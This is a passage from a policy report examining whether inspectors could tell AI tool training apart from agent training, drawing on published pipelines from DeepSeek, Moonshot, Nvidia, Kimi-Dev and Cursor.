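The Chinese company Moonshot AI reached a similar result from the opposite starting point. DeepSeek had started with a reasoner that was poor at using tools, while Moonshot's K2, released in July 2025, used tools but didn't write out long reasoning before it answered. Moonshot compared K2 only with other "non-thinking" models. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot generated a large collection of practice sessions with tools, then trained the model in a joint reinforcement learning stage that used both real and synthetic environments.

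Moonshot added long reasoning between tool calls in K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (February 2026) describes a single model with thinking and instant modes that handles both chat and agent work. DeepSeek started by combining chat with reasoning, and Moonshot by combining chat with tool use, but within about a year of R1 both had models that combined all three.

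K3, from July 2026, looks at first like a move back toward separate training. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which explains Moonshot's technical report, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and then distillation. The reinforcement learning produced nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort.

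The effort levels come from a limit on how many tokens the model may use on a problem. An attempt that goes over the limit gets a reward of -1. Moonshot started with the highest limit and gradually lowered it, which produced the models that think less.

Moonshot then combined the nine models through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model scores each token. The teacher was whichever of the nine matched the attempt's domain and effort level. For a software repair at low effort, for example, the low-effort coding model scored the attempt.

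Moonshot's abstract for its report, *Kimi K3* (2026), confirms that the company ran reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains and at "multiple reasoning-effort levels". The abstract doesn't give the number of experts, but two accounts of the full report also put it at nine. Diogenes / Oratis's study notes, *Kimi K3*, list the same order of stages, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that Moonshot built all nine experts itself.

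Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), offers the same model on the company's chat site, in Kimi Work, in Kimi Code and to outside developers. Users can still choose an effort level, with low, high and maximum as the planned settings, but the three domains are not among those settings.

### Specialists that an inspector could tell apart

Separate training is common in 2026, and in some pipelines agent runs are easy to tell from reasoning runs. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "agentic teacher" and a "reasoning teacher". Nvidia trained the agentic teacher on command-line, software engineering and search tasks in working sandboxes, with up to two hours for each attempt, and excluded single-step tasks.

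The reasoning teacher was trained on very different tasks, and an inspector who saw both task lists would be able to tell them apart within minutes. Its training set held 25,600 examples, and each batch was 90 percent science questions, 5 percent mathematics and 5 percent competitive programming. Another model checked the science and mathematics answers, and tests checked the code.

That is decent evidence against the idea that all training is now alike. But Nvidia started both teachers from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), taken 120 steps into an earlier reinforcement learning run, and stopped training the reasoning teacher after only 80 more updates. The two teachers therefore differ only in a fairly short stretch of training at the end of a long process. Nvidia made both as teachers for a later distillation stage, so neither was the intended product.

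Other developers draw the line in different places. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to separating a chatbot from an agent. Beam's developers trained an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation, and an "agentic expert" for reasoning and agent tasks. This division groups reasoning with agent tasks, much as DeepSeek's rewards did. A company that kept only the alignment expert would have a well-behaved chatbot, but it would lose the training meant to make the model good at hard problems.

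Four developers trained several specialists and combined them into one model at the end. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), about a model for command-line work, describes four specialists, each with "agentic" in its name. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes five, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, which went into a Korean model for long tasks such as office work.

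Developers disagree about when to combine chat, reasoning and agent training. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that training on mixed domains has a major advantage: the model can immediately use an ability gained in one domain in all the others. Its developers still trained separate expert models, because they didn't want to spend time making mixed training stable. They then merged the experts by calculating a single network's weights from theirs.

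*M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) argues more directly against DeepSeek's approach. It says that mixed reinforcement learning has to both merge skills from several domains and strengthen the model's reasoning, and that these goals compete and can harm individual skills. Its developers instead distilled three teachers into one student, which matched or outperformed a model given mixed training. They then gave the student mixed reinforcement learning anyway, on the same prompts, because a student that only copies its teachers can't do much better than they do. The experiments tested reasoning with images and text, so they don't establish what works best for agents.

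For a tools-only rule, the timing matters less than the fact that both methods produce one set of weights. Developers have ordinary reasons to want a single model, since it is simpler to sell and run than a dozen and a user's request often needs more than one skill. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to compare two mortgages may want a web search, some arithmetic and a readable explanation.

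| Pipeline | Separate models | Closest to a tool | How they become one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Six specialized domains, plus writing and question-answering | Question-answering or mathematics | Examples written by the specialists, then mixed reinforcement learning |
| *Kimi K3* | Nine | The three general models | On-policy distillation |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Agentic and reasoning teachers | Reasoning teacher | On-policy distillation |
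| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Two | Alignment expert | On-policy distillation |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Four | None, since all four are agentic | On-policy distillation |
| *K2-Horizon* | Five | Instruction following or scientific reasoning | Merging of weights |

### Could the "general" specialist count as the tool?

Given a pipeline like K3's, a regulator might propose a compromise that lets a company train the general models but not the agentic or coding ones. An inspector could check this during training, and the company would still have the general models to sell.

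However, a model labelled "general" may still be trained as an agent. *IQuest-Q1* describes a "general agentic expert" that covers web search and "working-agent tasks" as well as conversation and reasoning. One of DeepSeek's specialists is for general agentic tasks, such as planning a three-day trip by calling functions that look up hotels, restaurants and prices. "General" there means that the agent can do many kinds of things, which is the concern behind a tools-only rule. Moonshot's abstract names a general domain but doesn't rule out tool use by the models in it. The inspector would have to check the tasks themselves.

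Even if the tasks contain no tool calls, the inspector would know only about that run and not about earlier ones. The five experts in *K2-Horizon* all began after a mid-training phase (further text prediction on selected data) that was partly meant to teach agentic tool use, so even the instruction-following expert started from weights with some agent training. To certify Nvidia's reasoning teacher, an inspector would need to know what was in the 120 steps it shares with the agentic teacher.

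The harder problem is that a specialist model can pass inspection and later be combined with others into an agent. A company with nine runs like Moonshot's could show the inspector the three general runs, which contain only questions and answers. The inspector would correctly pass all three. The company could then distil the three resulting models and six agentic and coding models into a single agent and release it. In the terms used earlier, this would be a false negative, even though the company hadn't disguised any of the runs the inspector saw.

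Inspecting only the last run would not help much either. *Motif 3* switched off the environments' grading when it combined its seven specialists, so the final model learned from the specialists' probabilities without any reward for completing a task. An inspector who checked that run for the scores an agent earns on tasks would find none.

The compromise could work if the company deployed the general specialist as its product. The company would train it from a base that the inspector had also examined, then deploy those exact weights without further training. The inspector could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights (a short code that changes if any of the weights change) and later compare it with the deployed model's. This would let a company prove that it had kept a specialist separate. It wouldn't make the training of current products any easier to classify, because their developers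 combine the specialists. A company that agreed to stop early would also give up whatever its product could have gained by learning from the other specialists.

So an inspector has to examine the whole training pipeline. This means knowing every run that contributed to a released model and how the developer combined them, and being confident that no other runs exist.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

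Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that publish their weights and training methods. The companies with the strongest models reveal much less, and they don't state in their public documents whether they use one merged training stage, a set of specialists or something else.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training in two short paragraphs. They describe a mixture of filtered data and say that OpenAI's reasoning models learn "to reason through reinforcement learning", trying different strategies and recognizing their mistakes. The training section doesn't mention tools, environments or the order of the stages, so it is less informative on this point than the o3 announcement of April 2025. OpenAI had already used almost the same wording about reasoning for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6.

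The rest of the card gives some indirect evidence. OpenAI tested Astra in chat conversations, in conversations where it could act through connected services, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The same named model therefore answers questions and works unattended, which fits a merged pipeline well but doesn't show which kind of training produced which ability.

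The European Union requires a different disclosure, a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and examples of knowledge work by experienced professionals. OpenAI may also train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, depending on their settings, so records from a chat product and an agent product can go into the same model. The form covers where the data came from, and OpenAI's answers don't cover reinforcement learning stages, environments or tools, so an inspector could read all seven pages without learning whether the model had ever practised a task with several steps.

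Anthropic's account is even shorter. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, 5.1, again presents two configurations of one model. For Fable 5.2, the current version, the clearest public sign that chat and agent training have merged is that Anthropic sells the same model for both chat and Claude Code.

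Google DeepMind describes its model cards as "simple, structured overviews", and its *Model cards* index includes one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. Its cards for earlier models give an idea of how detailed these overviews can be. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* puts human-preference data and tool-use data in the same post-training dataset, and it mentions reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data, and Google (2026) repeated that list in its July summary for the European Union. The term "reinforcement learning data" could refer to algebra problems or to a simulated office with many software tools.

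These companies probably don't train their chat and agent models separately from start to finish. OpenAI included tools in o3's reinforcement learning in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic now use one model for both purposes. The companies may well train specialist models during the process, as Moonshot and Nvidia do. An inspector at any of them would have to start by asking for a list of all the training runs and a record of which models each run fed into.

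## Is a coding assistant trained differently from a coding agent?

Coding assistants are the hardest case for a tools-only rule, because almost everyone would count them as tools, and Aguirre lists them among the systems people should keep. But the name covers products that work differently. Some finish the line a programmer is typing. Some take a bug report and propose a repair by following a fixed series of steps. Others work through a project by themselves, editing and testing until they decide to stop. If developers trained these products in clearly different ways, an inspector could examine the training and block only the products that act on their own.

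### Completion, fixed workflow and agent

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a completion feature called Tab. It predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning on those choices. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

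$$
0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,
$$

so the model earns more by showing nothing whenever $p$ is below 25 percent. The training needs no sandbox, because the environment is the live product. Cursor sends an updated model to its users, and it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to do this and collect enough reactions for the next update. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

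*Agentless* (2024) describes a program that repairs bugs in large projects through localization, repair and validation. The program controls the order of the steps and prompts a language model to write all the text. It first asks the model which files look suspicious, then which classes, functions or lines. It pastes that code into a new prompt and requests several possible patches. It then has the model write tests that reproduce the bug, runs them along with the project's existing tests, and submits the patch that ranks highest.

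In a coding agent, the model decides what to do next. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave a model commands for searching a project, editing its files and running its tests, which it could use in any order. The model solved 12.5 percent of the problems, then a record, in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a later agent, mini-SWE-agent, that gives the model only a command line. The paper places RepairAgent between a workflow and an agent, because the model picks its own actions but the software limits which tools it can use at each stage.

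*PatchPilot* (2025) calls the two approaches human-based and agent-based planning, and points out that Agentless can't go back and try a different diagnosis if every patch fails validation. An Agentless product is a tool by the definitions used here, as long as a person decides whether to use the patch. It is also easy to train as a tool, because each step is a question with a single response and a program can check many of the responses. A developer can therefore use the single-turn RL that produced R1.

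### Kimi-Dev's training as a workflow

Yang, Wang and colleagues at Moonshot AI and five universities asked in *Kimi-Dev* (2025) whether this kind of training also prepares a model to be an agent. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, an open model with 72 billion parameters (weights), and trained it to repair software the Agentless way. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

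The researchers began with mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, drawn mostly from millions of GitHub bug reports and code changes. They then ran a "cold start", a round of supervised fine-tuning that gives a model some basic competence before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 generated the examples, reasoning at length both as a BugFixer, which wrote patches, and as a TestWriter, which wrote tests that reproduced bugs.

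By then the model was good at finding the right files, so the researchers used reinforcement learning only for editing code. Each prompt contained a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and the model made each attempt in a single response. A BugFixer attempt earned 1 if its patch passed all the tests for that bug and 0 otherwise. A TestWriter attempt earned 1 if its test failed on the faulty code and passed after the correct repair. The model made ten attempts at each problem, and the training code compared each reward with the group's average, much as GRPO does. The researchers set aside problems that the model had failed all 16 times, because identical scores provide no training signal, and brought them back as the model improved.

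An inspector watching this stage would have seen a model being trained as a tool. The scoring program ran patches in sandboxes, but the model never ran anything itself or saw a test result during an attempt.

At test time, the workflow had the model write 40 patches and 40 test files for each bug. It then gave patch $i$ the score

$$
S_i=\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{FP}(i,j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{F}(j)}+\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{PP}(i,j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{P}(j)}.
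$$

$\mathrm{F}(j)$ and $\mathrm{P}(j)$ are the numbers of tests in file $j$ that fail and pass on the original code. $\mathrm{FP}(i,j)$ is the number of failing tests that pass after patch $i$ is applied, and $\mathrm{PP}(i,j)$ is the number of passing tests that still pass. Suppose 10 tests fail at first and 50 pass. A patch that fixes 8 and breaks none scores 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. A patch that fixes 9 but breaks 15 scores 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, so the workflow submits the first patch.

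With this selection, Kimi-Dev solved 60.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that human programmers can solve. That was the best result for a workflow at the time. It solved 48.0 percent with only one patch and one test file per bug.

### From workflow to agent with 5,016 examples

The researchers then fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on 5,016 public trajectories in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked as an agent on software problems. They used no multi-turn reinforcement learning. The new agent, given up to 100 turns per bug, solved 48.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified in a single try, close to the 49 percent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in late 2024.

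The workflow scored 60.4 percent by choosing among 40 patches. Without that choice it scored 48.0 percent, which is the fairer comparison with the agent's 48.6 percent, so the gap between 60.4 and 48.6 doesn't show that the model got worse when it became an agent. Over repeated tries the agent did better. At least one of its 10 tries succeeded on 74.0 percent of the bugs, while the workflow took 30 tries to reach 73.8 percent.

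To find out which stage of training had helped, the researchers also made agents from three earlier checkpoints: the original Qwen model, the model after mid-training and the model after the cold start. They fine-tuned each on sets of 100 to 5,016 trajectories. The model that had completed reinforcement learning needed only 100 trajectories, or about 8.4 million tokens of training, to match the original model's best single-try score. The original model had needed all 5,016 trajectories and about 403 million tokens, 48 times as many, to reach that score.

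The agents' records also suggest that what carried over was mainly the skill practiced in single-turn training, writing a correct repair on the first try. The researchers checked each agent's first repair before the agent had tested it. Over three runs on the 500 bugs, this repair was correct in 484 cases for agents made from the original model and 605 for agents made from the fully trained one. Testing and revision then added 94 successes for the original model and 113 for the fully trained one. Better first repairs therefore accounted for 121 of the fully trained model's 140 additional successes. This division is rough, because the later part of each run included writing tests as well as reconsidering the repair.

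One bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows what a workflow can't do even with a good model. Certain objects had gained an attribute they shouldn't have, because one of the classes they inherit from lacked a declaration. In 40 runs as a workflow, Kimi-Dev never chose the right file. It usually picked the one where the objects themselves are defined, a reasonable guess. As an agent, it made a wrong repair, then ran a short test that showed the attribute was still there. It then wrote a script to list every parent class and found the one without the declaration. The agents made from the three earlier checkpoints also detected that their first repairs had failed, but none of them found the right class.

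The benefits of single-turn training did not last as well on other tests. On 300 newer bug reports and on 300 problems in nine other programming languages, the fully trained model adapted better than the original model when there were few trajectories to learn from, but the original got closer to it as the researchers supplied more.

### The agent data in Kimi-Dev's mid-training

The main objection to treating Kimi-Dev as a tool that became an agent is that its training already included agent data. Its mid-training used about 90 billion tokens of data, but it used the synthetic part four times, which brought the total to 150 billion.

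| Mid-training data | Size, in tokens | Times used | Tokens of training | Resemblance to agent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final code changes | 50 billion | 1 | 50 billion | Low: one prompt, one patch |
| Sequences of human code changes, with messages | 20 billion | 1 | 20 billion | Moderate: reasons alternate with edits |
| Synthetic reasoning about which files to change | About 10 billion | 4 | About 40 billion | Low: one prompt, one answer |
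| Synthetic tool use | About 10 billion | 4 | About 40 billion | High |

The researchers produced the synthetic tool use by having another Qwen model explore projects with imitation tools that could open a file, scroll through it or search a folder. The model used one tool at a time and read the result before choosing the next. The researchers then had it open some irrelevant files and inserted remarks in which it concluded that those files didn't need changing. They rewrote human code changes as a series of editing actions and ended each session with a command to stop. The tools couldn't run code, so Kimi-Dev hadn't practiced testing its repairs, but it had been trained on many examples of a model acting in a loop and deciding when to finish.

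This makes the 5,016 trajectories much less impressive. Their 403 million tokens added only about 1 percent to the 40 billion tokens of tool use the model had already trained on. The comparison of checkpoints also supports the objection. With little or no fine-tuning, the model that had only been through mid-training did worse than the later checkpoints, but it did about as well after fine-tuning on 200 trajectories. Mid-training therefore seems to account for most of the quick adaptation, and single-turn reinforcement learning for much less. But mid-training also included 110 billion tokens of other material, and the researchers' experiment on it varied the total amount of data, not the share with tool use, so the experiment can't show how well a model would adapt without agent data in its mid-training.

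The objection doesn't refute the whole result. Reinforcement learning on single edits, which involved no tools, still increased the number of correct first repairs. The original Qwen model also became a working agent after training on the same 5,016 trajectories, without Kimi-Dev's mid-training, though it was weaker and needed far more examples to reach a given score.

An inspector could have found the synthetic tool use quite easily, because the sessions came with a prompt listing the available tools. A rule could ban such data from the training of AI tools. The human code changes would be harder to ban, since they are ordinary public records of how programmers work. Yang and colleagues note that these records, which pair each change with a message explaining it, closely parallel how an agent alternates between reasoning and acting.

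Like K2-Horizon's developers, other companies have put agent data into mid-training. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes a coding model whose mid-training included synthetic agent trajectories, three stages before its agentic RL.

### Where coding agents stand in late 2026

Kimi-Dev's scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that is now dated. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the correct patches from memory. Its problems are also small by current standards. The median repair changes 7 to 10 lines, compared with 181 for the median task in CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its engineers' own work.

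Coding agents now do much longer jobs. Grok 4.7, which Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, takes 110 steps per task on a recent version of CursorBench. On DeepSWE v1.1, a newer software engineering benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1 percent (InfoQ, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports 71.0 percent for Grok 4.7 and 70.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi-Dev is still a useful experiment on what carries over from single-turn training, but its agent is far behind these models.

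### How companies train the assistants they sell

Completion models have their own training for a commercial reason. GitHub found that large models were too slow to suggest edits as a programmer types and that small ones were not good enough, so it trained a small model for its coding product, GitHub Copilot. It first trained on finished code changes, but the resulting model suggested too few edits to unfinished code. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited and fine-tuned the model on those sessions. After that, it used reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading each suggested edit.

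GitHub used a similar sequence for the model that completes code at the cursor. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, mid-training covered nearly 10 million repositories, fine-tuning taught the model to fill gaps without overwriting the code on either side, and reinforcement learning rewarded suggestions that were correct, relevant and helpful. An early version of the reward led the model to add too many comments, because longer completions scored better. GitHub does not mention tool calls or agent trajectories in its accounts of the training. This model and Cursor Tab are the clearest examples of widely used coding tools with separate training, although the published accounts date from 2025.

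Assistants that discuss and repair code can be trained as agents. Cursor's researchers describe Composer 2 as a model for agentic software engineering. They started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already trained for chat and agent work, and continued its pre-training mostly on code. They then trained it with large-scale agentic reinforcement learning, using nearly the same harness and tools as in the product. Composer 2 could read and edit files, run commands, and search the project and the web.

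Users often want Composer 2 only to answer a question or write a plan, as an assistant that couldn't edit code would. Cursor doesn't describe a separate model for these requests, but it does test whether Composer 2 leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. The same training run has to teach the model both to act as an agent and to recognize when to behave like a tool.

Cursor's later models have moved further toward agents. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 was trained the same way. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that model's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it from developers working with agents. Cursor also trained Grok 4.5 with reinforcement learning on other kinds of knowledge work, making it the company's first model for more than software engineering.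 Grok 4.7 had a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted toward problems that take many hours. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on November 30, 2026, but kept its agent harness.

OpenAI combined the assistant and the agent when it launched Codex in May 2025. Users could ask Codex to write code or to answer questions about a project, and codex-1, a version of o3, handled both. OpenAI (2025) said it had trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and that the model runs tests repeatedly until they pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a general model that handles software engineering, web browsing and computer use. Anthropic's public documents don't show how its models learned to code.

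Single-turn training for software repair continued into late 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a general reasoning model from Nvidia that used a simplified form of Agentless. Its reinforcement learning focused on writing the patch, so the model didn't have to plan a series of actions or use tools. But by 2026, Nvidia was training the agentic teacher described in the previous section, with software engineering among its tasks. None of the 2026 assistants discussed here that can discuss code or repair a project has a published training method that uses only single turns.

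### The distance in examples and computing

For a repair model like Kimi-Dev, the distance to a working agent was 5,016 examples at most. The researchers report that each fine-tuning run took between several minutes and two hours. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about

$$
6\times(7.2\times10^{10})\times(4.03\times10^{8})\approx1.7\times10^{20}
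$$

operations for the full set of trajectories. The same estimate for mid-training is $6.5\times10^{22}$, about 370 times as much. With only 100 trajectories, the additional training is about one part in 18,000 of the mid-training. A company could begin after an inspector had left and finish the same afternoon.

But these figures apply to a model that had already seen billions of tokens of tool use, and the examples came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already a capable agent. The resulting model was also an agent for fixing software bugs, not the general, highly capable kind that a tools-only rule would ban. Turning a modest agent into a strong one still takes a lot of training. Cursor needed both continued pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning to get from Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0 percent on the version of CursorBench then in use, to Composer 2, which scored 61.3 percent.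 Kimi-Dev doesn't show how much of that kind of training a good repair model could skip.

Composer 2 and codex-1 need no further training to go from assistant to agent, because the same model answers questions about a project and edits it. As with Claude Code, a company could switch either model between the two roles by changing the harness. Small completion models are probably much further from being agents, since their published training covers single suggestions and doesn't include choosing tools or reading results. An inspector could reasonably treat that training as evidence that a model is a tool, but a rule that allowed only such models would limit programmers to autocomplete.

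## Do the training tasks and rewards show which product is being built?

Suppose a company lets an inspector read every training task and every program that scores an attempt. The tasks might differ between two products even if the training algorithm is the same, and developers put much of their effort into them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model meant for long-running agents, says that the model's post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation". DeepSeek kept its usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. All the substantive changes to post-training were in the data. Automated pipelines wrote tasks and built environments, and the model made more attempts at more of them. The model also had a new architecture and new pre-training, so the tasks can't explain all of its improvement.

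### How DeepSeek made 85,000 agent tasks

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the company used 85,267 agent tasks in reinforcement learning, alongside reasoning and chat tasks in the same training stage.

| Type | Tasks | Share | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Real web search | Synthetic |
| Coding | 24,667 | 29% | Real coding tools | Taken from the internet |
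| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real programming notebooks | Taken from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | 1,827 synthetic environments | Synthetic |

DeepSeek calls all four types agent tasks, but each has an obvious use in a tool. A research assistant has to search, a coding assistant has to repair code, and a data analysis product has to run calculations.

Every task needs a result that a program or another model can check. People can't write tens of thousands of such tasks cheaply, so DeepSeek had models do most of the work. For a search task, one agent picks an obscure subject from web data, looks it up and writes a question with an answer. Several other agents then answer the question, and another agent with its own search tool checks every answer several times. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the original answer is right and all the other agents' answers are verifiably wrong.

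The coding tasks come from millions of GitHub bug reports, each paired with the human fix. An agent sets up an environment for each task by installing the software and running its tests. DeepSeek accepts the environment only if the fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none that passed before.

The general tasks need the most invention. DeepSeek gives an environment-building agent a category, such as travel planning, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. The agent then works through these steps:

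1. It finds or generates data and stores it in a database.
2. It writes functions for consulting the database.
3. It writes an easy task, a program that solves it and a program that checks the solution. The solving program can use only the functions and its own calculations, which shows that a model could solve the task with the same functions. If the check fails, the agent revises one of the two programs.
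4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs and adding functions where necessary.

DeepSeek discarded any task that its model failed 100 times out of 100, because the model would learn nothing from it under GRPO. The remaining tasks were still hard. DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to write them, and on a sample of 50 that model solved 12 percent in a single try, while GPT-5 solved 62 percent. A model can write tasks that it usually fails to solve because it builds the answer along with the task, which is easier than finding the answer afterward.

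A list of training tasks that an inspector reads before training may also be out of date by the end. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes new tasks during the run, based on the model's mistakes. When every attempt at a task succeeds, the method writes a harder version. When none does, it finds the step where the model goes wrong and writes an easier task around that step. When only some attempts succeed, it groups the failures by type and writes new tasks likely to cause the same mistakes. An inspector would need the records of the whole run as well as the original list.

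### A three-day trip from Hangzhou

DeepSeek prints one of its general tasks in full. A user wants an itinerary for a trip from Hangzhou on October 1 to 3, 2025, with no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction repeated. Every place has to be in the city where the user is staying that day. The budget for the second day depends on the hotel. If $h$ is the hotel's price in yuan, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the prices of the two meals, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the restaurants' ratings and $a$ is the price of the attraction, the plan has to satisfy

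$$
\begin{cases}
m_1+m_2<350,\quad \min(s_1,s_2)\ge 4.0,\quad a<120 & \text{if } h\ge 800,\\
\max(s_1,s_2)\ge 4.0,\quad a<180 & \text{if } 500\le h<800,\\
\max(s_1,s_2)\ge 3.2 & \text{if } 200\le h<500.
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the model proposes an 850-yuan hotel, meals at 140 and 190 yuan, restaurants rated 4.3 and 3.9, and a 100-yuan museum. The meals, at 330 yuan in total, and the museum are cheap enough, but the plan fails because one restaurant is rated below 4.0. If the model switches to a 620-yuan hotel and keeps everything else, the plan passes.

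A program can check these conditions almost instantly, but finding a plan that meets them is much harder. If each city had 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions, there would be 20 × 50 × 49 × 30 = 1,470,000 ways to fill one day. For three days in three given cities, there would be about $3\times10^{18}$ plans. The model has to narrow these down by looking things up, noticing conflicts and changing its choices.

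Someone planning a holiday could easily type this request into a chatbot. The answer would be an itinerary that the user can follow, change or ignore, so the product is a tool by the definitions used here. DeepSeek's 15 functions fit that reading, because 14 look up things like hotels, transport and weather, the last submits the answer, and none of them books or pays for anything.

But to produce the itinerary, the model pursues a goal over many steps and decides which function to call next and when to stop. A company could add a function that books hotels to the trained model. The model would already know how to choose the hotel, and booking it might take one more call. If the rule covers deployed systems, the trip planner is legal until the company adds that function. If it covers models that someone could "easily" turn into agents, in Aguirre's word, the training task counts as evidence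 against the company. The inspector can learn from the task what the model is practicing, but not whether the finished product will leave the booking to a person.

### Does a wide range of environments indicate an agent?

A single trip-planning environment doesn't show which product a company is building, but a company that builds 1,827 different environments may be trying to make a model that can work anywhere. A tools-only rule bans *general* agents, so this breadth seems to be the most promising sign in the task list.

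An experiment by DeepSeek supports the idea. DeepSeek took V3.2 after supervised fine-tuning and gave it reinforcement learning on only the synthetic general tasks, without long reasoning before each answer. It then compared the result with the same model before this training, and with V3.2-Exp, whose agent training had covered only search and code, on three benchmarks of tool use. In τ²-bench, the model serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark test whether it can operate external software through a common protocol.

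Training on the general tasks substantially improved the results on all three benchmarks, but training only on search and code did not. DeepSeek says its reinforcement learning had not included the benchmarks' environments or tools, so what the model learned carried over to unfamiliar software. The general tasks make up only 5 percent of the list, so an inspector who judged the run by its most common tasks would have given them little attention.

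The experiment is weaker evidence about breadth than it first appears. V3.2-Exp was an earlier release, not the same checkpoint trained on different tasks, so other differences in training may have affected the comparison. Like the benchmarks, the general tasks require calls to specialized functions, so they resemble the benchmarks more closely than the search and coding tasks do. To isolate breadth, DeepSeek would have had to keep the number and type of tasks fixed and vary only the number of environments.

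It also matters whether a developer could get a general agent from narrower training. If skills transferred freely, a developer could train on mathematics and code, show the inspector a narrow task list and still end up with an agent that could run an office. The available results suggest that transfer is partial:

- **From reasoning to tool use:** R1 was strong at mathematics but weak at function calling. V3.2-Exp had reasoning training as well as search and code, and still showed no improvement on the three tool-use benchmarks.
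- **From single answers to agent work in the same field:** Kimi-Dev's single-turn training on code repair increased the number of correct first repairs when the model later worked as a coding agent.
- **From synthetic to real software:** DeepSeek's invented databases and functions helped with the outside software in the MCP benchmarks.

Moonshot is more optimistic about transfer. In the abstract of *Kimi K3*, it credits reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains with "enabling compositional generalization", meaning the model can combine skills it learned separately. This suggests a developer needs to train on several domains, but perhaps not on every combination of them. The abstract gives no measurement of the effect.

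So agents probably need some breadth, at least to handle unfamiliar tools, but general-purpose AI tools need it too. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 tasks covering 612 occupations to train models for professional work. In one task, the model receives demand forecasts and price quotations for shipping cartons and works out what each supplier would cost. It then delivers a spreadsheet and a recommendation, and a manager still chooses the supplier. An AI research assistant for a consultant would do the same, and almost everyone would call it a tool.

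Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on another model's solutions to this range of work, and its Elo rating on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, rose from 879 to 1565. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 686-point gap means judges would prefer the higher-rated model's work about 98 percent of the time. A gain that large would give a company that wanted only to sell advice to managers a good reason to train this way. But the training would also look a lot like agent training, because the recorded solutions averaged 57 turns and 63 tool calls.

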